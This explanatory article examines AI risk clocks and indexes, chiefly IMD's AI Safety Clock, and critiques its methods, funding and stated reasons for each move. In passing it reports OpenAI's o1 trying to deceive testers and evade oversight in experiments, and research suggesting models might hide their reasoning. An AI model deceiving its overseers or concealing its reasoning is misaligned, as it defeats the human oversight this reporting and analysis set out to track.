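# Clocks, indexes and dashboards of AI risk

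## What are AI risk clocks and indexes, and where did they come from?

The AI Safety Clock is a symbolic clock that IMD, a Swiss business school, uses to show the public how dangerous it considers artificial intelligence. Midnight represents the point at which AI outside human control could seriously harm humanity. IMD started the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and moved it to its current setting of 18 minutes on 16 March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

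A reader who sees that figure in a headline can learn that IMD's team thinks the danger has grown since the previous setting of 20 minutes. The figure doesn't include the odds of a disaster or a date for one, and a reader can't tell from it whether two minutes is a large change or a small one.

Several other organisations publish similar indicators, which reduce a large and disputed subject to a time, a score or a percentage. The clocks copy a format that is almost eighty years old and have inherited both its fame and its difficulties.

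### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later the Bulletin turned from a newsletter into a magazine, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for its first cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. She set the hands there without any calculation, explaining that the position "suited my eye" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*).

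Today the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a group of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, decides by discussion each year whether to move the hands. It consults the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, told Scientific American for *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* in early 2016 that the setting was "not a numerical answer we got by running some sort of equation". He described it as the best judgement of experts who know the situations in detail, and declined to explain the procedure further.

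On 27 January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. AI was one of many reasons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board put most of its emphasis on nuclear rivalry and the failure of international cooperation, but it also cited the adoption of AI by armed forces, the Trump administration's revocation of an executive order on AI safety, the possible use of AI to design new pathogens, and disinformation. A companion text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), gives more detail on military uses. The board worries that even if a human always makes the final decision on nuclear weapons, that person may come to rely too heavily on opaque systems. The board announced a single four-second move for all these causes together, so the clock doesn't show how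 much of the move was due to AI.

### Why some people wanted a separate clock for AI

Michael Wade, the IMD professor who introduced the AI Safety Clock, explained his reasons in a Time essay a month after the launch. He wanted to make clear that the dangers of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (UAGI) are "real and present". UAGI is IMD's term for broadly capable AI that acts without human oversight and could cause significant harm. Wade thought regulation was falling behind, especially in the United States, where California's governor had just vetoed an AI safety bill. He called for an international body to monitor the technology, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

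IMD compares AI to nuclear weapons throughout the project. In another article from the clock's first weeks, it suggested that uncontrolled superintelligence could change the world as much as nuclear weapons changed geopolitics. If so, the best-known symbol of nuclear danger is a natural model. On the project's web page, *AI Safety Clock*, the team also says that the Doomsday Clock has been effective in raising awareness of nuclear risk and that a similar clock might do the same for AI, though it cites no measurement of that effect. At the launch, Wade said in IMD (2024) that the purpose was to "raise awareness, not alarm". The team says it pitched the clock to the mainstream media to reach people outside universities and business.

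IMD was also dissatisfied with existing warnings. Elon Musk had put the chance of an existential AI catastrophe at 20 to 30 per cent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had given a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. IMD regards most such predictions as speculative opinion and presents its own approach, which combines automated monitoring of news and websites with expert judgement, as more rigorous. That claim concerns the clock's inputs, and people still choose where to set its hands.

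A separate clock for AI would also show changes in risk that the Doomsday Clock might not, although IMD does not make this argument. The Doomsday Clock has a single setting for nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI, so it might not move at all if AI became much more dangerous in a year when nuclear tension eased.

Like IMD, the website INHUMAIN.AI has a clock modeled on the Bulletin's. It made its first assessment in October 2025. By February 2026 its clock, *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), stood at eight minutes to midnight, after an assessment of eight dimensions of risk.

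### Clocks, composite indexes and dashboards

Public indicators of AI risk come in three kinds, and a reader can do different things with the number in each case.

The IMD clock is the best-known AI risk clock. Its settings form an ordinal scale, which shows which of two states is worse but not by how much. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, have pointed out that on the Doomsday Clock, 23:58 does not mean half the risk of 23:59, and the step from 23:54 to 23:55 need not be the same size as the step from 23:56 to 23:57.

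A composite index combines several separate measurements into one number or grade. Schools produce one when they turn an exam mark and a coursework mark into a final mark. Suppose a pupil scores 80 in the exam and 50 in coursework. If the exam counts for 60 per cent of the total, the final mark is 68. If coursework counts for 60 per cent, it is 62. The pupil's work is the same in both cases, and the final mark differs only because the weights (how much each component counts) have changed.

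The AI Overlord Index, a monthly score of how far AI has taken over, is built on this principle. In the Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026), the score was 40.5 out of 100, up 0.8 points in a month. Underneath it lie gauges with very different readings:

- what AI does on its own, 65.3
- money and computing power, 54.3
- what AI can do, 51.0
- the "brakes" on AI, 39.2
- how much people lean on AI, 24.8
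- what AI has broken, 16.5

The headline score doesn't show that spread. It is 40.5, while the plain average of the gauges is about 42 with or without the brakes, so the Bureau of AI's rule for combining the gauges also affects the result. The Bureau also projects a date for the end of human control, December 2031. In the November issue, that date moved a month later even though the score had gone up, because the recent rise was smaller.

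A dashboard is a regularly updated page that shows several indicators side by side. Some dashboards state probabilities, which express how likely events are on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. If a weather service gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, rain should fall on about thirty of them, and anyone can check by counting the rainy days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that states probabilities. Every week, several frontier models (the most capable current AI models) search the web and submit probabilities for various catastrophes.

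A probability of catastrophe needs a deadline and a threshold for how much harm counts as a catastrophe, whereas a clock can be set without either. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with which the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO on 11 September 2026, cites expert estimates that the chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which describes the institute's expert survey, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. Given the deadlines and the threshold, a reader can say that these experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is about seven times as likely as one by 2030. The experts may be badly wrong, but that comparison has a definite meaning, which a comparison between clock readings of 29 minutes and 18 minutes does not.

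These kinds overlap in practice. A clock is also a composite index if its maker scores several dimensions of risk, combines the scores and shows the result on a clock face.

### What a minute can mean

Nobody has defined how much risk a minute on these clocks represents, so readers interpret the minutes for themselves, usually as time remaining or distance covered.

It is hard not to read the Doomsday Clock as a measure of time left, since clocks tell time. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) presents it as showing the time that remains for people to prevent a worldwide disaster. In the same article, Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, calls it a metaphor for the amount of danger. Those quantities differ because a nuclear war could begin within hours and still be unlikely on any given day, whereas the Greenland ice sheet would take a century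 or more to melt even in the worst case. The Scientific American writer therefore concluded that one minute on the clock could stand for anything from a day to a hundred years. Bell said at the January announcement that "the clock does not predict the future," as Levy (2026) reported in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*.

IMD (2025) has issued the same warning about its own clock, which it describes as a signal of trends and not a prediction of dates. The clock's pace can't predict a date because nobody has specified that each minute must represent the same amount of added danger. Readers need the warning because a date is so easy to calculate. The hands moved 11 minutes in the 18 months from September 2024 to March 2026, and at that pace they would reach midnight around August 2028.

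Wade fell into the second habit himself. In Time he wrote that with the clock at 29 minutes the world was "about halfway there". This is true only if the countdown began at 11 pm, in which case the present setting of 18 minutes would put the world 70 per cent of the way to midnight. If the countdown began at noon, the world had already gone 96 per cent of the way when the clock was launched. IMD's description of the clock gives no starting hour, so there is no basis for either percentage.

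The Doomsday Clock's recent settings show that a minute on the clock doesn't represent a fixed amount of risk. In 2016, with the clock at three minutes to midnight, the Scientific American writer wondered whether the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists would soon have so little room left that it would have to move the clock in seconds. The Bulletin has since switched to seconds. By its own account, the clock stood at two and a half minutes in 2017, two minutes in 2018, 100 seconds in 2020, 90 in 2023, 89 in 2025 and 85 in 2026. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) attributes the change of unit to the need to address rapid global changes. Taken literally, the settings would imply that the world deteriorated thirty times as much between 2017 and 2018 as between 2023 and 2025. It seems likelier that the board had little room left on the clock and still wanted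 to show a move.

The direction in which a clock moves is still informative. When a group moves its clock towards midnight by the same standards as before, it is telling the public that it thinks things have got worse. This is information about the group's opinion, and the Scientific American writer thought the Doomsday Clock really measures how worried the board's members are. Over long periods even the direction becomes doubtful, because the Bulletin weighs different threats today than it did in 1947. It first took climate change into account in 2007, for example. Calling 85 seconds the closest ever therefore means comparing judgements about different lists of dangers, on a scale whose first setting an artist chose by eye.

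### Why the settings of different clocks do not compare

In early 2026 three clocks gave three settings, each with its own midnight.

| Clock | Setting | What midnight stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 85 seconds (January 2026) | Humanity destroys its world with dangerous technologies of its own making |
| AI Safety Clock, IMD | 18 minutes (March 2026) | UAGI could be dangerous for humanity |
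| *The AI Doomsday Clock*, INHUMAIN.AI | 8 minutes (February 2026) | Irreversible harm from AI |

These clocks don't measure a common quantity, so their readings can't be converted into each other the way Celsius can be converted into Fahrenheit. We therefore can't infer from them that INHUMAIN.AI considers AI more than twice as dangerous as IMD does, or that the world's dangers as a whole are much greater than those of AI.

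IMD defines midnight as the point at which harm becomes possible, while INHUMAIN.AI defines it as harm that nobody can undo. Harm has to become possible before it can become irreversible, so if both clocks used the same scale of time, IMD's should be closer to midnight, but it is ten minutes further away. The two makers may disagree sharply about AI, or their minutes may represent different lengths of time; readers can't tell which from the settings.

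IMD's definition of midnight has also varied. At the launch, IMD (2024) described it as the point when UAGI could inflict "significant harm on humanity", while Wade wrote in Time of a tipping point that could bring existential risks. An attack that blacked out a large country for a week would meet the first description but fall far short of the second. A year later, IMD defined midnight as the moment when UAGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. That is close to circular, because UAGI is uncontrolled by definition. *Nuclear apocalypse or AI apocalypse?* (2024), in the Swiss watch magazine Europa Star, asks what would happen if the hands of IMD's clock struck twelve and answers "Nobody knows".

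The EA Forum contributors observe that the Bulletin also does not seem to define its own midnight, the destruction of the world, precisely. When the Scientific American writer pressed Mecklin on the phrase, he defended it for nuclear war because smoke and debris could darken the sky and starve most of humanity. For climate change, he described famines, droughts and mass migration that would drastically change civilisation but not necessarily end it.

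## How does IMD set its AI Safety Clock?

A small team at IMD sets the clock by judgement. It gathers news about AI using a monitoring system, considers what the news means for three properties of AI and for the rules that govern it, and then chooses a number of minutes. IMD has described the first two steps in much more detail than the third.

### The makers and their funder

Michael Wade and Konstantinos Trantopoulos wrote the articles in which IMD explained its clock settings of December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026. Both are business specialists. Wade is a professor of strategy who directs IMD's Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation. Trantopoulos, an adviser and research fellow at the school, works with executives and investors on growth, capital allocation and the commercial effects of new technology. At the launch, IMD credited the first setting to "a team of experts"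 at the centre but named only Wade.

The centre mostly helps companies adopt AI. IMD describes the centre's work as giving organisations "evidence-based advice" on digital and AI transformation, drawing on its dealings with thousands of executives a year. IMD also advertises executive courses on the same subject on the project's web page, below the clock.

In June 2024, three months before the clock's launch, IMD (2024) announced a grant from a company called TONOMUS, merged its digital business centre with its AI initiative, and named the result the TONOMUS Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation. It did not disclose the amount of the grant in the announcement. Wade held a TONOMUS professorship, and the centre was overseen by an advisory board with three representatives from TONOMUS and three from IMD.

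TONOMUS, which was paying for the centre that warns the public about AI, is also a large investor in AI. It is the technology subsidiary of NEOM, Saudi Arabia's project to build a new urban region. The Saudi state controls NEOM through its sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is NEOM's chairman, according to Semafor. When the subsidiary took its present name, TONOMUS (2022) listed the Saudi communications minister as its chairman and put that year's investment in AI-driven products and related technology at 1 billion dollars.

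The connection drew ridicule within weeks of the launch. Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* argued that fear of an all-powerful AI is another kind of hype, which makes the technology look impressive and distracts from the harm it already does. On that view, a warning clock serves an AI investor's interests. The article offers no evidence that TONOMUS influenced the setting, though, and the clock's makers have used it to demand stricter regulation, which an AI investor would not obviously want. When the grant arrived, Wade said it would let the centre work "freely and independently". Articles about the clock up to September 2025 ended with a note that the views were the authors' own and that TONOMUS did not necessarily endorse them.

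Even so, the funder had an interest in the subject and held half the seats on the advisory board. Outsiders can't retrace how the team sets the clock, so they have to trust that the team is independent.

In spring 2025, IMD's page still had TONOMUS's name in the titles of both Wade and the centre. By September 2026 the name was gone from both, and the March 2026 article has no such note. It isn't clear from the change of name whether the funding ended too.

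### What the clock is supposed to track

IMD's short definition of UAGI (uncontrolled AGI) is harmful AI without human oversight. Its longer definition adds that such a system would excel at cognitive tasks, adapt to new situations, carry out complex operations unsupervised in many environments, and act on the physical world.

IMD uses this to derive the three dimensions it tracks. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems across different fields. Autonomy is how far it can operate and adapt without a person directing it. Execution is AI's ability to act on the world, "including infrastructure, social networks, and even weapons".

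Execution, the third dimension, is the most loosely defined. IMD at one point defines it as the ability to perform physical tasks, but also includes social networks and financial markets, which a program can disrupt without performing any physical task. In its article on the clock's first move, IMD (2024) described execution as the links between AI and critical infrastructure. A humanoid robot that folds laundry fits only the physical-task definition, while a program that schedules power stations fits only the 2024 one.

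IMD follows all three because it thinks the danger comes from their combination. A clever system that waits for instructions can do only what it is told, but an autonomous one can devise a strategy and act on it unobserved. IMD's example is an AI that finds weaknesses in financial markets and exploits them without anyone knowing. Even a sophisticated and autonomous AI, IMD says, "poses a limited risk if it cannot execute its plans". If it can, and it runs a power grid or a transport network, IMD thinks it could cause mass casualties.

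### Does the argument imply multiplication?

Multiplying the scores for the three dimensions fits IMD's argument better than averaging them. Suppose a future AI scores 9 out of 10 for sophistication, 9 for autonomy and 1 for execution. (These scores are invented, as are the others below.) The average is 6.3, which suggests a fairly serious danger, but IMD says such a system poses a limited risk. Multiplying the scores gives 81 out of a possible 1,000, or about 8 per cent of the maximum, which is consistent with IMD's statement.

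Multiplication also makes the effect of a new development depend on the other scores. If autonomy stands at 5 and execution at 2, an improvement in sophistication from 5 to 6 raises the product from 50 to 60. If execution stands at 8, the same improvement raises it from 200 to 240, four times as much. With an average, the improvement would count the same in both cases. IMD's argument requires the effect to grow with execution, because better reasoning should worry us more once AI has access to the power grid.

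So the argument rules out plain addition, but it doesn't quite establish multiplication, because other rules would also fit, such as taking the lowest of the three scores. Wade has used the language of multiplication, writing in Time that "the risks multiply" once AI reaches critical infrastructure, and in IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) that an AI's independence makes the danger "exponentially magnified". But people use such phrases without having a formula in mind.

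One sign that the team doesn't set the clock this way is its starting position. The project's web page gives no starting hour for the countdown, but IMD mentioned in passing in its article on the first move that the clock runs from 11 pm to midnight. Wade's remark that the world was "about halfway there" at the launch therefore has a basis, because 31 of the 60 minutes had gone.

If the share of the hour elapsed were the product of the three dimensions, each as a percentage of its maximum, equal scores of about 80 per cent would have been needed to reach 31 minutes in September 2024. Even with sophistication and autonomy at their maximum, execution would have had to be at 52 per cent. Yet a year later, IMD described the position at launch as "early signs of agents" for autonomy and "limited physical-world impact" for execution.

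Scores of 80, 50 and 25 per cent fit those descriptions much better, and averaging them puts the clock at exactly 31 minutes gone, or 29 minutes to midnight, which was its first setting. Multiplying them gives 10 per cent, which would have started the clock at 54 minutes to midnight. IMD may convert danger into minutes less directly, in which case this test isn't valid. If the conversion is direct, the first setting doesn't follow from IMD's own account of why AI is dangerous.

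When the team explains why it moved the clock, it also seems to be adding up separate developments. In December 2024 it cited the "alarming number" of significant developments in a short period and discussed them topic by topic. If it took their combined effect seriously, it would ask what each new model makes newly possible, given the agents and infrastructure already in place.

### The evidence the team collects

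The best-known input is IMD's in-house dashboard, which tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The team adds expert reports and desk research. On the technical side, IMD lists large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), AI chips, agents that act on their own, weapons, robotics and critical infrastructure. IMD concentrates on language models because they are the most capable general-purpose systems available today.

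For regulation, the team follows international and national rules, voluntary guidelines, and AI companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set out how each company will handle dangerous abilities in its models.

The dashboard's size shows how widely the team reads, which is useful because a few people following the subject in their spare time would miss a good deal. But the number of sources doesn't affect how much each item counts, and news monitoring also reflects how much companies and journalists publish. If twice as many firms announce AI agents, the dashboard will register twice as many announcements, whether the danger has doubled or the firms have merely adopted a fashionable word. The team has to judge which has happened, and it doesn't explain how.

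Accounts of the inputs also differ. According to the press release reprinted at the launch in Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, the clock is based on technologies and announcements from "over 3,500 companies and governments". That figure could be a garbled version of the 3,470 news feeds or a separate count.

The other main input is expert opinion. IMD says it uses independent experts because research shows that combining several people's assessments improves accuracy, especially when each person works alone. The principle is sound because the errors of independent judges partly cancel out, but the benefit shrinks if the judges work in the same building, read the same dashboard and talk before they decide. IMD doesn't say how many experts it consults, whether each proposes a time, or how it reconciles their views.

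In September 2025 IMD published an article on the clock's first year that quoted the school's president and three of its professors, who teach strategy, analytics and AI. The article presents them as commentators, so they may not have helped set the clock. On the project page, IMD concedes that "few, if any, true experts exist" in AGI risk and says it plans to consult more specialists in AI and governance.

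### Where regulation comes in

Regulation is an awkward case. IMD calls it "central" to the assessment, but it isn't one of the three dimensions.

IMD's writings suggest different places for regulation in the clock. According to the project page, the team examines both technology and regulation within each of the three areas, so a law requiring human supervision of agents would presumably lower the reading for autonomy. IMD's September 2025 table of the clock's first year lists American deregulation under execution, next to weapons and robots, although a change in the law doesn't give AI any new ability to act on the world. In *AI on the brink*, Wade treated regulation as a separate force, writing that the clock moves away from midnight whenever "meaningful guardrails" come into effect.

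These arrangements would produce different clocks. A strict international treaty could cancel out a year of technical progress if regulation works as a separate brake, but it might have little effect on the clock if regulation counts only as part of execution while models and agents keep improving.

Wade gave two examples of regulation moving the clock, and neither matches the published settings. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill shortly after the launch, and Wade wrote in early November 2024 that the veto had "moved us closer to midnight". But the clock stood at 29 minutes both before the veto and in his article. The reasons for the December move did include the veto. Wade also wrote that Europe's AI Act had helped to push the clock back. The Act became law before the clock existed, so it can only have affected the first setting. Either the team keeps an unpublished running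 figure, or Wade was speaking loosely.

IMD acknowledges that the effect of a rule is hard to judge. It says that regulation is only as effective as its implementation, and it doubts whether a legal duty to keep a "human in the loop" does much good if the human is careless, biased or too trusting of the machine. It also tracks non-binding guidelines, on the grounds that they often become law later. It says it assesses these "differently" from binding rules but doesn't explain how. The team must therefore decide how much a law, a half-enforced law and a company's promise each reduce the danger, and readers can't see those decisions in the clock's setting.

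### From evidence to minutes

Several things are missing from the clock's web page and from the articles on the settings of September 2024, December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026:

- the weight of each dimension, and of regulation
- a score for any dimension at any date
- the names of the experts whose assessments the team combines
- a rule for turning evidence into minutes
- a reason for starting at 29 minutes in particular

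IMD also offers a white paper, *The AI Shift*, which it describes as an overview of global AI developments from October 2025 to March 2026.

The September 2025 table comes closest to a set of scores. It has a row for each clock setting and a column for each dimension, but the cells contain phrases instead of numbers. Under autonomy, for instance, "early signs of agents" becomes "first agentic AI breakthroughs", then a "proliferation" of agents, then deployment across whole companies. The phrases show autonomy increasing, but not how much it contributed to any move of the clock.

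The closest IMD comes to a rule is a list of signals in its article on the present setting. IMD says that the next move will probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crosses "certain thresholds". It names agent systems that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, and models that plan strategically over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. It also mentions the growing role of AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure. The list is useful because readers can see in advance what the team will look for. But IMD doesn't specify when a threshold counts as crossed or how many minutes the clock would then move, so two people could watch the same agents at work and disagree about whether the oversight was minimal.

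IMD said in 2025 that the clock's starting point reflected rapid progress in language models, the first experiments with agents, and robots' limited ability to act. These are reasons to start the clock well short of midnight, but they would equally support starting it at 20 or 40 minutes to midnight.

When the clock launched, Wade told the Indonesian magazine InfoKomputer that the risk of uncontrolled AGI has four phases (low, medium, high and critical) and that the world was passing from medium to high. If each phase takes up a quarter of the hour, the high phase begins at 30 minutes to midnight, and a clock at 29 has just entered it. The team may have first decided which phase the world was in and then chosen a time to match. The critical phase would then begin at 15 minutes to midnight, three minutes from the clock's current time. This is a guess, as IMD doesn't mention the four phases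 on the clock's page and the fit may be a coincidence.

The missing scores matter most to readers who disagree with the team. For example, someone might think that humanoid robots add little to the danger because a hostile AI could do far more damage through computer networks. If the scores and weights were available, that reader could quickly work out where the clock would stand without the robots, instead of having to accept or ignore the setting as it is.

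Gizmodo's writer similarly complained that the Doomsday Clock has an "army of impressive minds" behind it, while IMD's clock has no such scientific backing. The comparison is fair about the people involved but less fair about method, since the Bulletin also doesn't explain how its board turns discussion into a specific time on the clock.

### An ageing web page

IMD promised at the launch to update its methods and data regularly. It has since moved the clock's hands four times but left most of the clock's page unchanged.

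In September 2026 the page still gave the same source counts as in September 2024, more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Websites close and new ones open, so the figure of 3,470 is unlikely to have stayed correct for two years unless the team deliberately froze the list. A fixed list would make assessments easier to compare over time, but it would leave out any publication founded since. IMD does not indicate whether it froze the list or left the count out of date.

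The questions and answers on the page are out of date. IMD still answers a question about the clock's findings with "we are 29 minutes to midnight", although the same page announces 18. It also describes OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024, as "recently introduced". In the page's introduction, IMD writes that agents have moved from prototypes to mainstream business use and that AI is part of critical infrastructure, but further down it describes agents as being in their early stages and the use of advanced AI in infrastructure as "still limited".

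Some of the stale passages concern the evidence IMD cites. IMD lists California's safety bill among the promising efforts at regulation and uses it to show how voluntary guidelines become legal requirements, but the governor vetoed the bill in the month the clock launched. The page also cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a company policy that directly addresses catastrophic risks. In a March 2026 article, IMD reported that Anthropic was replacing that policy with a more flexible one whose commitments were not binding, and called this a striking shift.

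The team may still be keeping the assessment up to date, since its articles on each move cover many recent events. But the page is the only standing description of the method, and a visitor can't tell whether the team still uses the 2024 method or has changed it without updating the text.

### The claim to be more rigorous

IMD presents this approach as more rigorous than the forecasts of well-known individuals. Besides Musk's and Hinton's figures, it cites a 10 to 15 per cent chance of civilisational catastrophe from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10 per cent from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

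IMD calls its approach more rigorous but says that it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AGI. It says that trying to do so is "like placing a bet on the lottery" when nobody is sure a ticket exists.

Those two statements are compatible if rigour refers to how the team works. A group that follows the same three dimensions every few months, using a wide range of sources, is more systematic than a businessman who names a percentage in an interview. But it is odd to call the clock more rigorous than a set of predictions and then say it isn't a prediction. IMD has also called the clock a gauge that "estimates how close humanity is to a tipping point", which is hard to do without making some claim about the future.

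The clock is also subject to the subjectivity that IMD objects to. The team analyses expert opinions of the kind it calls speculative, and adds the opinions of its own experts. In Time, Wade defended the first setting as "based on hard data", citing AI's mastery of the game of Go, its success in business school exams and its first steps in steering cars and drones. These are facts, but they don't establish that the clock should be set at 29 minutes to midnight. On the project page, IMD says only that it "aspires" to quantify its three dimensions.

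People normally trust a systematic method because others can repeat it. If IMD published its scores and its rule, a second team could apply them to the same evidence and see whether it also got 18 minutes. Hinton's 10 per cent is a personal opinion, and nobody can repeat the thinking behind it, but it refers to a definite event, human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. If a forecaster publishes many statements of that form, others can check the forecaster's record. No event short of midnight could show that the clock should have stood at 25 minutes in March 2026 instead of 18.

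## When has the IMD clock moved, and for what reasons?

IMD has moved the clock four times since its launch, always towards midnight.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Move | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | first setting | Rapid progress in language models, first experiments with agents, robots that could do little |
| 18 December 2024 | 26 | 3 minutes | Agents, open-source models, closer ties between AI companies and armed forces |
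| 25 February 2025 | 24 | 2 minutes | Cheap open-source models such as DeepSeek's, more agents, heavy American and Chinese investment, American deregulation, companies putting sales ahead of safety |
| 19 September 2025 | 20 | 4 minutes | Military AI, agents deployed across whole companies, stronger models, AI in robots and infrastructure |
| 16 March 2026 | 18 | 2 minutes | Four major models in 25 days, agents in mainstream business use, robots, military AI, a split between European and American regulation |

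IMD explained three of the moves in long articles, but the February 2025 move seems to have had none. The date of that move comes from IMD's September 2025 review of the clock's first year. The five reasons in that review match the ones IMD gave on the clock's web page in spring 2025. On 5 September 2026, IMD's page still showed 18 minutes.

### December 2024 and February 2025

In December 2024, IMD gave most of its examples under the heading of autonomy. Anthropic had released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Microsoft had introduced ten agents for work such as sales and finance, and OpenAI planned to launch Operator, an agent for online transactions, in January 2025. Investment in start-ups that make agents had risen by 81.4 per cent in a year.

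On sophistication, IMD cited an open-source model from the chipmaker Nvidia, new chip projects at OpenAI, Huawei and Amazon, and OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems step by step. In controlled experiments, o1 had tried to deceive people and get around oversight. The evidence on execution was almost entirely military. OpenAI had joined the defence company Anduril to work on anti-drone systems, Anthropic had agreed to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta had opened its Llama model to military use. On regulation, IMD cited California's veto and the deregulation it expected from President-elect Donald Trump.

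Some of these items can't explain a change since the launch. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board in June 2024, three months before IMD first set the clock, but IMD still listed the appointment among the developments behind the December move. Operator hadn't been released by then, and Trump's deregulation hadn't begun. Two months later IMD gave agents from OpenAI and deregulation under Trump as reasons for the next move, so it may have counted both twice, first as plans and again once they had happened.

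The February 2025 evidence is much thinner. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models were powerful and cheap, belongs under sophistication, as does the American and Chinese investment. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity belong under autonomy. The other two items, deregulation and the companies' retreat from safety, fit best under regulation, although IMD files both under execution.

IMD's account of the December move has also changed. In the September 2025 review, IMD professor Amit Joshi attributes that move partly to "the rise of Chinese models". The December 2024 article mentions no Chinese models, and its only Chinese example of new technology is a Huawei chip. Joshi may have been thinking of DeepSeek, which IMD gave as a reason for the February move.

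### September 2025 and March 2026

When IMD moved the clock four minutes in September 2025, it cited three advances in sophistication: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive simulations, and a new design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Under autonomy, it described six business products for building or managing agents, Wells Fargo's decision to use agents throughout the bank, and a network on which agents have their own digital wallets. It also claimed, in a single sentence, that models can now carry out sophisticated cyberattacks rather than only advise on them.

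The evidence on execution included Ukrainian and Chinese military AI, a shop in China for humanoid robots, and an American push to use AI in critical infrastructure. On regulation, IMD objected that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan put speed ahead of caution.

In March 2026, IMD reported further advances in sophistication. xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a flagship model between 17 November and 11 December. DeepSeek had reportedly matched GPT-5 at a tenth of the training cost. On autonomy, Microsoft had put agents in the Windows taskbar, and GitHub had launched a tool for running several coding agents at once.

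Much of the article was about execution. Tesla was converting car production lines to make humanoid robots. xAI had agreed to put its model Grok on classified military networks without restrictions on use, and the Pentagon had threatened to end its contract with Anthropic unless the company removed its safeguards for military use. Ukraine had doubled its drone production to 4.5 million a year, and autonomous navigation had raised the drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. On regulation, the European Union was enforcing its AI Act while the American government was trying to override state laws on AI.

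### Four minutes, then two

Without the minutes, a reader of these two articles might well guess that the clock moved further in March 2026 than in September. IMD reported more new models in March and wrote that the weaponisation of AI had entered "a dangerous new phase". IMD doesn't explain in either article how it chose the number of minutes.

One possible explanation is that IMD had already counted some of the March evidence. In September 2025 it wrote that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". Six months later it used almost the same words for what it called the most defining shift of the new period. If the team noticed the overlap, it would have had less new evidence to count in March. European enforcement may also have cancelled out part of the increase. Or the team may have become less impressed by new models, since it wrote in March that the next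 move would probably depend on other things.

The same difficulty arises with Trump's revocation of earlier executive orders on AI safety. IMD anticipated it in December 2024, cited deregulation in February 2025, and mentioned the revocation again in March 2026. The revocation can't help explain a move between September 2025 and March 2026, because the protection was already missing in September. Mentioning it again is reasonable if the team reassesses the whole situation each time, since the protection is still missing.

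IMD called the four-minute move in September 2025 the clock's "biggest leap yet", but it followed the longest gap between announcements, nearly seven months. The move averaged 0.6 minutes a month, compared with about one minute a month up to December 2024 and 0.9 up to February 2025. The March 2026 move averaged 0.3 minutes a month.

In the same article, IMD wrote that the first year's nine minutes showed an "accelerating pace of risk escalation". But the clock moved five minutes in the first five months and four in the next seven, so its pace slowed, even when each move is counted as a share of the minutes left. Because the scale is ordinal, we can't conclude that the danger was growing more slowly, but IMD can't use the minutes to show that it was growing faster either.

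### Which items are about uncontrolled AI?

An item is directly relevant to the clock if it makes uncontrolled AI more likely, harder to stop or more destructive.

The o1 experiments are relevant by that standard because a model that deceives its testers is harder to control. The claim about cyberattacks is relevant too, if a model can carry them out without help. In March 2026, IMD reported research in which Anthropic's models detected thoughts that experimenters had planted in them. IMD took this as a sign that models might learn to monitor themselves and hide their reasoning. The spread of agents through ordinary businesses is also relevant because it gives any future misbehaving system more places to act.

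Much of the military evidence is harder to classify. A drone that steers itself to a target after losing contact with its operator has some autonomy, but a soldier launched it and it is doing what the soldier wanted. The main danger is war between people with better weapons. IMD also cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who put frontier models in charge during simulated nuclear crises and found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Those models hadn't escaped anyone's control, but the study is a good reason not to give AI such decisions, which matters for the clock if armed forces are moving towards doing so.

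Other items have little to do with the clock's subject:

- The payments company Block cut over 4,000 jobs, 40 per cent of its staff, and cited AI as the reason.
- A UN report found that 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's are in the group most at risk of automation.
- Chinese companies made nearly 90 per cent of the humanoid robots sold in 2025.
- Meta signed chip agreements worth more than 100 billion dollars with AMD.

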